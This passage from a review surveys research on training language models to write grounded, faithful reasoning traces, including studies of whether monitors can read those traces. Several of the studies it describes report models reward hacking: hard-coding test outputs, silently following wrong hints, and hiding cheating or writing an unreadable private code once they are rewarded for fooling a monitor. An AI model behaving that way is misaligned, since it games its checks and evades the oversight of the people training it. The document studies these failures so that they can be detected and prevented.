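An interpreter can't check a claim about a passage of text, so people or other models have to judge it. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected step labels for this purpose in *GRACE*. They gave ten models questions with the source passages. Two of the four datasets required facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the other two contained logic questions from exams. A step passes if every claim in it is supported by the passages or follows logically from them. This is grounding, which the paper calls context faithfulness.

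A true statement can fail this test if the passages don't support it. In one example, a model must name the main airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. The passages name his club but not its location. The model adds from memory that the club is in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and gives the correct airport. The annotators marked the step about Bromma as ungrounded. The label therefore measures whether the model kept to its sources, which is useful when the sources are supposed to be the only evidence.

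Pham and colleagues had three language models label the steps of 160,000 traces, and the models agreed on 79.2% of the steps. They took 6,915 traces on which the models largely agreed as training data. For the test set, they had people label 437 traces on which the models disagreed. Of the test traces with at least one ungrounded step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The test traces were chosen to be difficult, so the rate may differ for ordinary responses.

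Pham and colleagues then trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to label steps, and used it in a reward:

reward = answer score + share of steps that are grounded

The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the answer shares with the reference. A response in the wrong format loses 1 point. Unlike CodeThinker, this method does not withhold the answer reward when a step is wrong. If the model misreads both numbers in the shelf problem but still reaches 34, its trace can earn as much as a fully grounded trace with a wrong answer.

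The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen3. Two larger models, one Qwen and one Gemma, judged what share of the steps were grounded.

| Model and reward | Answers, logic | Answers, facts | Grounding, Qwen judge | Grounding, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B, answer only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B, answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
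| 4B, untrained | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B, answer only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B, answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B, untrained | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B, answer only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B, answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

With the answer reward alone, the smallest model's answers improved while its grounding score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding the step reward raised grounding to 74.6 and improved the answers a little more. The 8-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern with smaller changes, but the 4-billion-parameter model's grounding rose slightly even without the step reward. Adding the step reward there gained about one point or less, which could be noise.

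The judges are not independent of the reward. The Qwen judge helped label the training steps, as did a Gemma model, so training could have taught the models to satisfy standards that these judges share, including their mistakes. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the labels had an F1 score of 68.6 for finding ungrounded steps in the human-labelled test set, and the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 81.5. The test steps were deliberately hard, but the reward must make many errors on cases like these.

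Judging each step separately can also penalise a model for correcting itself. In one exam question, a seller commits fraud only if he knows an item is defective. A model first writes that the seller in the passage committed fraud. It corrects this in the next step, writing that he knew little about the item's condition, and then chooses the right answer. The first step still counts as ungrounded, so a trace that left out the mistake would get a higher reward.

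### Two methods called FaithRL

In February 2026, two research groups each published a method called FaithRL. Both train models on questions with source passages and check individual steps, but they use different checks and treat the same step differently.

*FaithRL*, by Gui and colleagues, relies on datasets that mark which passages a question needs. Suppose one document gives the number of books on the library shelf, another lists the loans, a third lists the returns and a fourth gives the year the library opened. The first three are the evidence, and a verifier checks whether each step draws only on them. Under GRACE, the step "The library opened in 1931" would count as grounded, but it fails here because the question doesn't need it.

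This check determines which steps in a rollout the GRPO advantage affects. In the setting that worked best for Gui and colleagues, a positive advantage makes only the rollout's supported steps more likely, and a negative advantage makes only its unsupported steps less likely. A misreading that happens to lead to the right answer, 34, is therefore not reinforced, and a correct subtraction in a failed attempt is not penalized.

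They also changed the answer reward so that a model could admit that it didn't know. They made some questions unanswerable by removing one of the required passages. If x is the share of questions the model answered correctly before training, and y is the share it answered wrongly, then the reward is:

- +y for a correct answer, or for declining an unanswerable question
- 0 for declining a question that has an answer
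- −x for a wrong answer

On an answerable question, with a reward of y for a right answer and a penalty of x for a wrong one, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of py − (1 − p)x. This is positive only if p is greater than x / (x + y). On the MuSiQue-Full benchmark, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave correct responses 59.2% of the time and wrong ones 16.3% of the time. With these rates as x and y, guessing would be worthwhile only if p were above 78%. The threshold is lower for a model that starts out making more errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 54.1% correct and 32.8% wrong, it would be 62%.

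The table shows averages for Qwen2.5-7B on three benchmarks. The remaining responses wrongly declined to answer.

| Training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| GRPO with the new answer reward | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with the step check | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Both changes | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The full method halved the number of wrong answers while keeping almost the same number of correct ones. Most of the reduction came from the new answer reward. Adding the step check recovered correct answers that were lost with the cautious answer reward alone. By itself, the step check lowered accuracy by five points, which counts against using it as a general replacement for ordinary GRPO.

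The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, but the method trains for this. Tests on mathematics problems, which were not in the training data, are more informative. In these tests, a language model compared the steps with published solutions. On GSM8K, 68.3% of the steps were sound and belonged to a correct response, compared with 52.3% after ordinary GRPO. The method used 13.7% more computing time than GRPO, but a greater obstacle is that most datasets don't mark the evidence for each question.

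The other FaithRL, from *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026), avoids this requirement. It checks each sentence of a trace with HHEM-2.1, a small model that detects statements a given text doesn't support. Nie and colleagues worked with reasoning models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, whose traces were often much worse than their answers. When a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters answered questions about news articles, 67.4% of its answers were grounded, but only 6.0% of its traces had no ungrounded sentences. The 6.0% figure exaggerates the problem because it counts sentences that hardly affect the answer. When Nie and colleagues counted only the sentences most relevant to the answer, 39.1% of traces had no ungrounded sentences.

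Nie and colleagues also tested whether a misreading behind a correct answer did any harm. For each case, they had GPT-5.2 write five new questions about the misread details and kept the one that caused the most errors. The DeepSeek model gave ungrounded answers to 59.5% of these questions. The rate for a typical question would be lower, but a misreading that made no difference to the first question could still lead to a wrong answer to the next.

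Their reward gives −1 to every sentence of a response with a wrong answer. If the answer is right, supported sentences get +1 and unsupported ones get −1. The table compares this with the method of Gui and colleagues, assuming that correct answers have a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative advantage.

| Answer | Step | Gui and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Supported | Encouraged | Encouraged |
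| Right | Unsupported | Ignored | Discouraged |
| Wrong | Supported | Ignored | Discouraged |
| Wrong | Unsupported | Discouraged | Discouraged |

Nie's rule is stricter about misreadings behind correct answers, but it also penalizes good steps when the answer is wrong. A second part of the method reduces this penalty. When HHEM-2.1 finds an unsupported sentence, the system keeps the text before it and has the model regenerate the rest. Suppose the model correctly writes that the shelf holds 45 books, then misreads the number of loans. The new version keeps the first sentence and may give the number of loans correctly.

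GRPO then compares two responses that differ only after the first sentence. If the original earns 0.2 and the new one 0.8, the sentence they share gets the average, 0.5. The misreading scores 0.3 below that average and the corrected version 0.3 above it, so the comparison locates the error even if the reward only scores whole responses. For the DeepSeek model, leaving out this step lowered the average answer score from 62.3 to 54.3 and the share of grounded answers from 79.8% to 67.2%.

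A model could increase its reward by repeating safe sentences from the source. To discourage this, Nie and colleagues subtract 0.2 when a sentence closely resembles an earlier one, and more each time the model repeats the same point. By the fifth repetition, a supported sentence earns no reward. Another penalty discourages repeated phrases. Removing the sentence penalty lowered the answer score by 1.2 points, and removing the phrase penalty lowered it by 7.6, so the models seem to have been prone to repeating themselves.

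A separate judge, Qwen3-32B, measured the share of ungrounded sentences in traces about news articles:

| Model | Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | Right | 21.0% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | Wrong | 40.6% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Right | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Wrong | 19.7% | 11.5% |

Because this judge did not supply the reward, the improvement can't come only from exploiting HHEM-2.1. But the comparison is with untrained models, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking steps. A training curve for the DeepSeek model compares Nie's method with an ordinary answer reward. With the ordinary reward, the model's answers became better grounded, but more of its traces contained ungrounded sentences. With Nie's method, both the answers and the traces improved.

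The gain in accuracy depends heavily on the model. With Nie's method, the DeepSeek model's average answer score rose from 44.9 to 62.3, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 38.7. A drop that large suggests that the GRPO run itself had problems. Qwen3-1.7B probably gives a fairer comparison. Its score was 69.3 before training, 69.9 with GRPO and 73.7 with Nie's method.

### Checking searches and image descriptions

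A search agent is a model that looks up information while it reasons, so its trace includes search queries and the retrieved text. In *Beyond Correctness: Rewarding Faithful Reasoning in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) measured whether the query follows from the thought before it, whether the next thought reflects the retrieved information, and whether the answer follows from the thoughts. They found considerable room for improvement in agents trained with answer rewards.

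These links can fail separately. Suppose an agent needs the number of returned books. The first link, between the agent's stated plan and its action, fails if it thinks "I need the returns" but searches for the library's opening hours. The second, grounding, fails if it searches for the returns, finds the number 7 and writes "They returned 6". The third, agreement, fails if it calculates 34 and answers 36. FrameThinker's rules against conflicts between thought and action check a link like the first.

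When a question is about an image, a reasoning step can misdescribe something that the prompt's text doesn't mention. In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe an image before reasoning about it. They rewarded the description if a language model could answer the question correctly from the description alone. A vague description such as "a shelf with some books" would fail if the question was how many books there were.

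This check relies on the known answer, not the image. A description could be mostly invented and still pass if it contained the detail the question asks about, or even the answer itself. The check therefore measures whether the description is sufficient to answer the question, much as Yu and colleagues' SR score does for a trace. A reward for a box drawn around an object can be tied more directly to the image by comparing the box with one a person drew, but someone must first draw boxes for the training images.

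### Letting a solver compute the answer

All these methods reward a model for writing better steps but still let it write the answer itself. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) instead takes the answer from a solver. A language model first translates the question into a program, with comments that break the question into smaller ones, and the solver then runs the program. Depending on the task, the solver can be a Python interpreter, a logic engine or a planner.

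For the library shelf, the model might write:

```
# How many books are left after the loans?
left = 45 - 18
# How many are there after the returns?
answer = left + 7
```

The interpreter returns 34 as the answer, so the model cannot calculate 34 and then report 36, as it could with an answer box. Changing 18 to 20 in the program would change the answer to 32, which anyone can confirm by running it. Because the answer always comes from running the program, the two are guaranteed to agree. The method needed no training, and it was more accurate than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on nine of the ten benchmarks that Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues tried.

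The guarantee applies only once the program exists, and nothing ensures that the program represents the question correctly. If the model misreads the problem and writes `45 - 17 + 6`, the interpreter will return 34, and a check of the final answer will miss both mistakes. On questions about general knowledge, the model may also have to put facts into the program from memory. The solver can draw valid conclusions from these facts but can't check whether they are true.

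The guarantee doesn't extend to how the model chose the program, either. It could copy 34 from an answer key and write:

```
answer = 34
```

This program produces the answer, but it gives a reader no reasoning to inspect. The guarantee also doesn't cover the comments, because the interpreter ignores them. A comment could describe the wrong calculation, or give a false reason for the right one, without changing the output.

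CodeThinker can check every listed value because its question is already a program, and the interpreter can compute the correct state at each block. When the question is in ordinary language, someone still has to check the translation. For the shelf problem, they would compare 45, 18 and 7 with the original text, which is the same kind of judgment that GRACE's annotators made about each step.

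## How can training make the trace show what drove the answer?

A trace can contain only true steps and still leave out what decided the answer, as when a model copies 34 from an answer key and writes correct steps to match. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training for disclosure, so that the model mentions in the trace whatever influenced its answer, or for dependence, so that the model takes its answer from the trace.

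A model can disclose an influence without depending on its trace. Suppose the prompt adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 36", and the model writes:

```
<reasoning>I get 34, but the professor says 36, so I'll go with 36.</reasoning>
<answer>36</answer>
```

The explanation in the trace might have no effect on the model's answer of 36. If a tester changed both mentions of 36 in the trace to 35 and the model still answered 36, the model would be reading the number from the prompt. A trace can also determine the answer but leave out what influenced the reasoning, as when a hint the trace doesn't mention leads the model to write a one-sided argument that then decides the answer.

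### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

A second model can use a trace to predict how the first will answer an altered question. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this test into a training method:

1. A program adds a hint to a question with two options, such as the user's opinion or a fake answer key.
2. The model answers the question with the hint and without it.
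3. A simulator, which is another language model, reads the question with the hint, the trace and the answer. It predicts what the model answered without the hint.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the trace to be explicit about the hint's role. It tries up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes traces that led to correct predictions more likely, and traces that misled the simulator less likely.

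The process then repeats with the newly trained model, for up to six rounds. The table shows how the process would treat four responses to the shelf problem, where the options are 34 and 36 and a professor suggests 36.

| Answer with hint | Answer without hint | Trace | Likely prediction | Training makes the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 34 | A false calculation ending in 36 | 36 | Less likely |
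| 36 | 34 | "I get 34, but I'll follow the professor" | 34 | More likely |
| 34 | 34 | A correct calculation | 34 | More likely |
| 36 | 36 | "I get 34, but I'll follow the professor" | 34 | Less likely |

In the last row, the model would have chosen 36 anyway, so its claim to have followed the professor is false. The method therefore discourages the model from falsely claiming to have followed the professor, as well as from failing to mention it when it did, but it does not discourage the model from following the professor.

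For each question, training lowers the quantity

loss = −R log p(good response) − 0.4 × R log(1 − p(bad response))

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on an example, and the second lowers the probability of the misleading response. The weight R is 5 when the trace changes whether the simulator is right, compared with a simulator that sees the answer but no trace.

Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and Qwen3 models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. They scored disclosure with

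G-mean = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of other answers cleared)

This is roughly the square root of Xiong and colleagues' monitorability score. A model gets a low score if it never mentions hints or if it attributes every answer to one.

Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the simulator caught 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, while wrongly flagging fewer than 3% of the others. The simulator that saw no trace hardly improved, so the gain came from what the model wrote in its traces. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points. Training on six kinds of hint also made the model better at disclosing six kinds it had not seen.

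Prompting helped much less than training. The best prompt, which described the simulation test in detail, raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean by 11.1 points, compared with 35.9 for training. Increasing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort made little difference.

Hase and Potts also tested the rewriting step by comparing it with reinforcement learning that sampled eight responses per question and rewrote none. The G-mean reached 78% in two hours with rewriting, but took more than ten hours to get there without it. On unseen kinds of hint, the scores were 81% with rewriting and about 67% without. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while it was 133 with rewriting, so disclosing a hint does not require a longer trace.

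In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether a woman was wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and adds that they think the answer is no. After training, the model writes that eating it was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes, then adds, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answers no. Hase and Potts say that the trace before training did not mention the user's opinion, but in the trace they print, the model notes that the user thinks the answer is no, then argues for no on other grounds. Training therefore taught the model to give the user's opinion as a reason for its answer, which is a stricter standard for disclosure than mentioning it.

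The method worked poorly on hints against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. The model learned to disclose hints against an option on its training questions but not on new ones.

Hase and Potts also tried the method without hints. A language model wrote a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least", and the simulator had to predict the answer to it. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from more predictable answers instead of more informative traces, and on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, there was no improvement. In a further experiment, Hase and Potts put the hint only in the altered question, so the model had to guess in advance which hint to discuss,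 and it often guessed wrong. The same difficulty may explain the weak result without hints, because a model can disclose an influence it has met but can't cover every change that someone might make to a question.

### Teaching a model to admit a shortcut before it learns one

Disclosure is most useful if it survives later training that rewards bad behaviour. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does with Llama 3.1 8B in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. They applied their method, verbalisation fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning.

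Some training examples came from MMLU questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer without any acknowledgment in the trace. For these, Claude 4 Sonnet made small edits to the reasoning that the model had written without the hint, so that it stated that the model was following the hint. The edits started from unhinted reasoning because a hint often distorts the argument that follows it. Where the hint had no effect, the training example kept the unhinted reasoning unchanged. The model trained on 3,352 examples with two kinds of hint.

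Next came reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. In 90% of the prompts, a hint pointed to a wrong answer, and only that wrong answer earned the reward. The other prompts had no hint and rewarded the correct answer. There were seven kinds of hint, including the two from fine-tuning. Turpin and colleagues then measured

undetected hacks = (1 − disclosure rate) × share of responses that follow the hint

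They compared their method with consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore hints, and with no preparation. A judge decided whether each trace clearly credited the hint. The table covers the five kinds of hint absent from the fine-tuning.

| Preparation | Disclosure before RL | Disclosure after RL | Undetected before RL | Undetected after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
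| Consistency training | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

After reinforcement learning with the flawed reward, all three models followed hints at least 99% of the time. Before that, consistency training had looked like the best choice because the model rarely followed hints. The fine-tuned model gave the wrong answer on almost every hinted question, but its trace usually included the reason, so the 6% does not mean that it rarely cheated.

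Disclosure rose from 43% to 94%, even though the reward didn't depend on the trace. Turpin and colleagues had expected something like this. A model that already reasons openly about hints can find the reward that way, and training then strengthens the habit. Yu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave a model a few expert traces before training it with an outcome reward. Fine-tuning slightly lowered accuracy on questions without hints, from 73% to 70%. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on these questions was about 63%, compared with 65% for the model that wasn't fine-tuned first.

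Hase and Potts compared the two disclosure methods on MMLU with gpt-oss-120b. Their own method raised the G-mean by 27 points, and verbalisation fine-tuning raised it by 5. The comparison did not include the later stage of reinforcement learning that Turpin and colleagues designed verbalisation fine-tuning for.

### Rewarding the link between trace and output

In the experiment with the flawed reward, admitting to cheating did not lower the model's reward. A developer might also use a monitor, a language model that reads traces for signs of cheating, and lower the reward whenever it finds some. The model then earns more reward if it cheats without admitting it. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) looked for a reward that would keep traces informative under this pressure without anyone having to label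 the cheating.

Their reward uses the mutual information between the trace and the output, given the prompt. In the notation used earlier for prompt (P), trace (C) and answer (A), this is I(A; C | P). They estimate it for each rollout in a GRPO group of 16:

information score = log p(answer | own trace, prompt) − log(average of p(answer | trace, prompt) over all traces in the group)

Suppose one response in a smaller group of four answers 34, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9 after the response's own trace. With each of the other three traces instead, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The average over the four is 0.5, so the score is log(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.59. If 34 had the same probability with all four traces, the score would be 0. That could happen because every trace is vague and the model relies on the prompt, or because every trace contains a clear calculation that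 ends in 34. The reward therefore gives little information about trace quality when all the rollouts agree. Training also divides the score by the output length, scales it and caps it.

Since the calculation swaps traces while keeping the prompt fixed, it measures a form of dependence. The hope is that dependence will bring disclosure with it. Let Y be whatever the monitor looks for, such as whether the output cheats. Anwar and colleagues prove that a perfect monitor's gain in accuracy from reading the trace as well as the prompt is at most √(2 × I(Y; C | P)). They also show that

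I(A; C | P) = I(Y; C | P) + I(A; C | Y, P)

The reward raises the left side, but only the first term on the right helps the monitor. Suppose a trace shows which variable names a program will use but not that the program hard-codes the test answers. The trace makes the output more predictable but doesn't help the monitor detect cheating. Monitoring therefore requires a link between trace and output, but that link alone is not enough.

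Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on three tasks with loopholes, using versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

- Python problems, where the reward required only two visible tests to pass. A hidden third test checked for a general solution.
- Hard mathematics problems, where any negative answer earned the same reward as the right one.
- Translating theorems into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, where the reward required only that the result compile. A meaningless statement could pass.

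Some of the loopholes were easy to find by design. The model saw examples of cheating before the Python task, and its instructions for the mathematics task included hints about the negative answers. The monitor was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B.

When the model was trained with the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply on mathematics and Lean, although nothing penalised traces that revealed the cheating. The model wrote what looked like real reasoning, then used the loophole in its answer. Adding a reward for convincing the monitor made the traces more misleading on all three tasks. In the Python task, cheating declined for about 400 steps, then returned once the model had learned to hide it.

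Adding the information score kept the monitor accurate. Cheating disappeared on the Python problems, never developed in mathematics, and became less common in Lean. In Python and mathematics, the final monitor was about as accurate as with a reward based on the true labels. Each curve is based on only three training runs, but the pattern is similar across those two tasks.

A separate judge also scored the final traces from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how fully they set out the reasoning behind the answer.

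| Reward | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Task and monitor | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Task, monitor and information score | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

In the mathematics column, rewarding the model for convincing the monitor raised coverage from 2.1 to 3.3 but made the traces more deceptive. A long derivation that looks complete can score well on coverage even when the answer comes from a loophole, so the monitor's accuracy is better evidence that the information score helped.

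### Making the answer depend on the trace

Early work on training models to make their answers depend on their steps used smaller models. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) tested twelve language models and found that they did not reliably use their intermediate steps when they answered. Their remedy, FRODO, has two modules. The first learns to write correct steps, and the second learns to reason from the steps it receives, including counterfactual ones. In the library shelf example, such training could change the number left after the loans from 27 to 28 and teach the second module to answer 35. Paul and colleagues report that FRODO's answers followed its steps more closely than did the answers of a model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and that FRODO also did better on unfamiliar test sets.

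*Faithfulness as Information Flow*, the source of the sufficiency, completeness and necessity conditions, takes a different approach. Jia and colleagues keep GRPO's rollouts, rewards and advantages as they are. After GRPO has scored a group of rollouts, it runs the model over them again to work out how to change the parameters. Jia and colleagues tried four changes to this second pass:

- The *update mask* stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt, so the update has to explain the answer through the trace.
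- The *gradient mask* lets the answer attend to the prompt as usual, but blocks the learning signal that would pass back along those links. This avoids a mismatch in the update mask, which trains the model under conditions it doesn't meet when it writes.
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the trace's positions contribute directly to changes in the parameters.
- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the model to cope with the disturbance. This weakens shortcuts from the prompt without blocking them.

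CoT Gradient works inside each layer of the network. A linear layer normally computes Y = XW + b, where X holds the representations of all the tokens and W holds the parameters. CoT Gradient splits this into

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) × fixed(W) + b

Here m is 1 for trace tokens and 0 for the rest. fixed(W) passes back no learning signal but has the same values as W, so the output doesn't change. If the model reaches an answer by reading a hint at the answer position, the update doesn't directly strengthen that computation, but it can still strengthen the trace computations that helped produce the answer.

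None of the four methods completely isolates the answer from the prompt, because a hint can still pass through the trace's internal representations, as it can with the masks used for measurement. The model also uses the same parameters at every position, so a change learned from the trace alters how it processes the prompt.

The methods differ greatly in how much extra computation they need. The table shows how this grows with the number of tokens (s), attention heads (h) and layers (L), and with the width of the internal representations (d). For FACT, ℓ is the layer where the disturbance begins and p is the length of the prompt.

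| Change | Extra computation | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Update mask | s² × h × L | s² × h × L |
| Gradient mask | s² × h × L | s² × h × L |
| CoT Gradient | s × d² × L | s × d × L |
| FACT | (L − ℓ) × s × d² | p × d |

The two masks also rule out FlashAttention, a standard technique for computing attention quickly with little memory. The maximum length of prompt and response was 1,024 tokens in the arithmetic experiment and 11,024 in the mathematics experiment. This increase multiplies the extra work by about 116 for the masks and 11 for CoT Gradient. Jia and colleagues found the masks infeasible for the mathematics experiment.

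### Arithmetic with a hint that is usually right

In the first experiment, Gemma3-1B solved arithmetic problems with a hint from a Stanford professor that was correct 75% of the time. Copying the hint would therefore give about 75% accuracy, and the model settled near that level under ordinary GRPO. As training went on, it followed wrong hints more often, but its traces rarely contained the hint.

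All four changes made the hint appear in the trace much more often. Overall accuracy mostly stayed near 75%, but CoT Gradient was considerably more accurate than the others when the hint was wrong, so it partly prevented the shortcut as well as exposing it.

However, the measure of disclosure is weak because it counts every trace that contains the hinted number, and three quarters of the hints are correct. If the professor suggests 34 and the model ignores the hint but works out 34 itself, the trace still counts as mentioning the hint.

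A second test is more convincing. Jia and colleagues changed the hinted number either in the prompt or in the trace, and measured how far each change moved the answer's probabilities:

balance = (effect of changing the trace − effect of changing the prompt) / (sum of the two effects)

If changing the trace has an effect of 0.6 and changing the prompt has an effect of 0.2, the balance is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Under ordinary GRPO, the balance became increasingly negative, which means the prompt's copy of the hint had more influence than the trace. The balance stayed near or above zero with the two masks and CoT Gradient, and improved less consistently with FACT. A balance near zero means the prompt still had about as much influence as the trace, so the answers did not come from the trace alone.

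### Code repair with tests that the model can see

The second experiment gave Gemma3-4B faulty programs and visible tests, and rewarded repairs that passed the tests. The model could fix the program or write a lookup table that only returns the expected output for each visible test. In the published example, the prompt explicitly forbids lookup tables.

All five versions of training led to the same behaviour. Nearly every program passed the visible tests, only about 32% of hidden tests passed, and lookup tables became more common. The traces almost never showed the table with ordinary GRPO, and the gradient mask did no better. The table often appeared in the trace with each of the update mask, FACT and CoT Gradient, most consistently with CoT Gradient. Gemma3-12B gave similar results.

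The training mostly made code visible in the traces. In the published example, the three traces that disclose the shortcut contain the lookup table, presented as a corrected version of the program. None of them includes a statement that the model is about to cheat the tests. The main measure checks for lookup code inside the trace, and a judge that looked for the strategy gave a similar ranking. The answer does depend on such a trace, since the model can copy the table from the trace into its final program. But a reader who checks that program would find the same table there.

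### Wrong hints that appear only in the test

In the third experiment, Jia and colleagues tested whether the effect carries over to a shortcut absent from training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, using ordinary GRPO or CoT Gradient, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems.

The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed the wrong hints about as often, so CoT Gradient did not make the model harder to mislead. When misled, the model trained with ordinary GRPO revealed the hint in its traces less and less as training continued. Under CoT Gradient, about 90% of the traces behind misled answers contained the hinted number by the end of training, and the share in which the model explicitly acknowledged the hint stayed stable. Because every hint was wrong, a correct calculation would not normally produce the hinted number, so the 90% figure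 is better evidence of disclosure than the mention rate in the arithmetic experiment.

CoT Gradient was designed to make answers depend on traces, but its most consistent benefit across the experiments was disclosure. It reduced reliance on a wrong hint only in the arithmetic task. Jia and colleagues' gradient measures shifted towards the trace in all three experiments, although those measures capture only very small changes.

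### What the methods need and how a model could game them

The methods make different demands on a developer:

| Method | Extra models in training | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | A simulator and a copy of the model to rewrite traces | Pairs of original and altered questions |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | A judge and an editor | Known hints, before reinforcement learning |
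| Information score | None | The model's probability for each answer with each trace in its group |
| Changes to the update | None | Control over attention or gradients inside the model |

The first two methods need someone to choose which influences to test, but they work through text. Hase and Potts trained their models through an online service. Most of Jia and colleagues' changes alter the network's calculations, so they would be impossible through a service that accepts only examples and rewards, but nobody has to anticipate the shortcut. The information score falls between these approaches. It needs no labels or hints, but with 16 rollouts it requires 256 combinations of answer and trace for each prompt.

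Changing the update gives the model no trace score to game, but a hint can still affect the answer through the trace's internal representations without appearing in its text. Counterfactual simulation does score the trace, and a model can improve that score by becoming more predictable instead of more open, as happened on two of the datasets with related questions. It could also learn phrases that a particular simulator interprets well. The weight R also risks teaching the model to follow hints, because a trace usually changes the simulator's prediction only when a hint has changed the answer, so those examples get the most weight. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept hint-following roughly constant in large models and that higher values could increase it.

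The simplest way to game the information score would be to write the answer in the trace several times. Anwar and colleagues tested this by training gpt-oss-120b on science questions, with prompts that described the reward. When they told the model that predictable answers received a higher reward, 55.1% of traces contained the answer at least twice, compared with 3.8% under the standard prompt. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of responses, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that it made no meaningful difference to the score. However, the average score was about a quarter higher with the prompt about predictable answers than with the standard prompt (0.064 compared with 0.051).

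A private code is a more serious problem, because the model calculates the information score from its own probabilities. In another test, a 3-billion-parameter model solved equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044 and earned extra reward if a monitor predicted that its answers would be wrong. Five runs included the information score. One model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote clear steps. Three partly fooled it, for example by writing mistakes in the trace and ignoring them in the answer. The fifth wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow and achieved by far the highest information score, although it could no longer solve most of the equations. Scoring the trace with another model's probabilities might discourage such codes, but Anwar and colleagues left that for later work.

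## What goes wrong when the trace itself is rewarded?

The methods described so far mostly try to improve the trace, but developers who read traces to catch misbehaviour often try to avoid grading them. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, a post from May 2026, explains why the company has a policy against scoring traces directly when it trains reasoning models ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). OpenAI monitors traces during training and after release, and it had found earlier that penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it.

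A mathematics tutor needs a trace with correct, easy-to-follow steps, even if the model found the answer some other way, while a monitor needs a trace that shows what the model is doing, including any messy or wrong steps. Rewarding clear steps helps the tutor, but it can make the trace less useful to the monitor if the model learns to write clear steps that have less to do with its answer.

The risk depends on which part of the trace the reward covers. A format reward checks only the tags, not the reasoning between them, so it gives the model little incentive to change what that reasoning reveals. An agreement reward compares only the trace's conclusion with the answer. A penalty on unwanted thoughts scores the same content a monitor would later look for, so the absence of those thoughts after training is no longer good evidence about the model.

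### How the text can change while the computation stays the same

Suppose a model can solve the library shelf problem before it writes anything, and four rollouts all answer 34. A judge gives 0.9 to the two that end with "Let me check: 27 + 7 = 34" and 0.6 to the two that don't. If we add the judge's score to an outcome reward of 1, GRPO gives the first two an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the model learns to write that sentence more often. But it already had its answer, and the update doesn't make it check anything. As with a format bonus, even a tiny difference between the judge's scores would have this effect.

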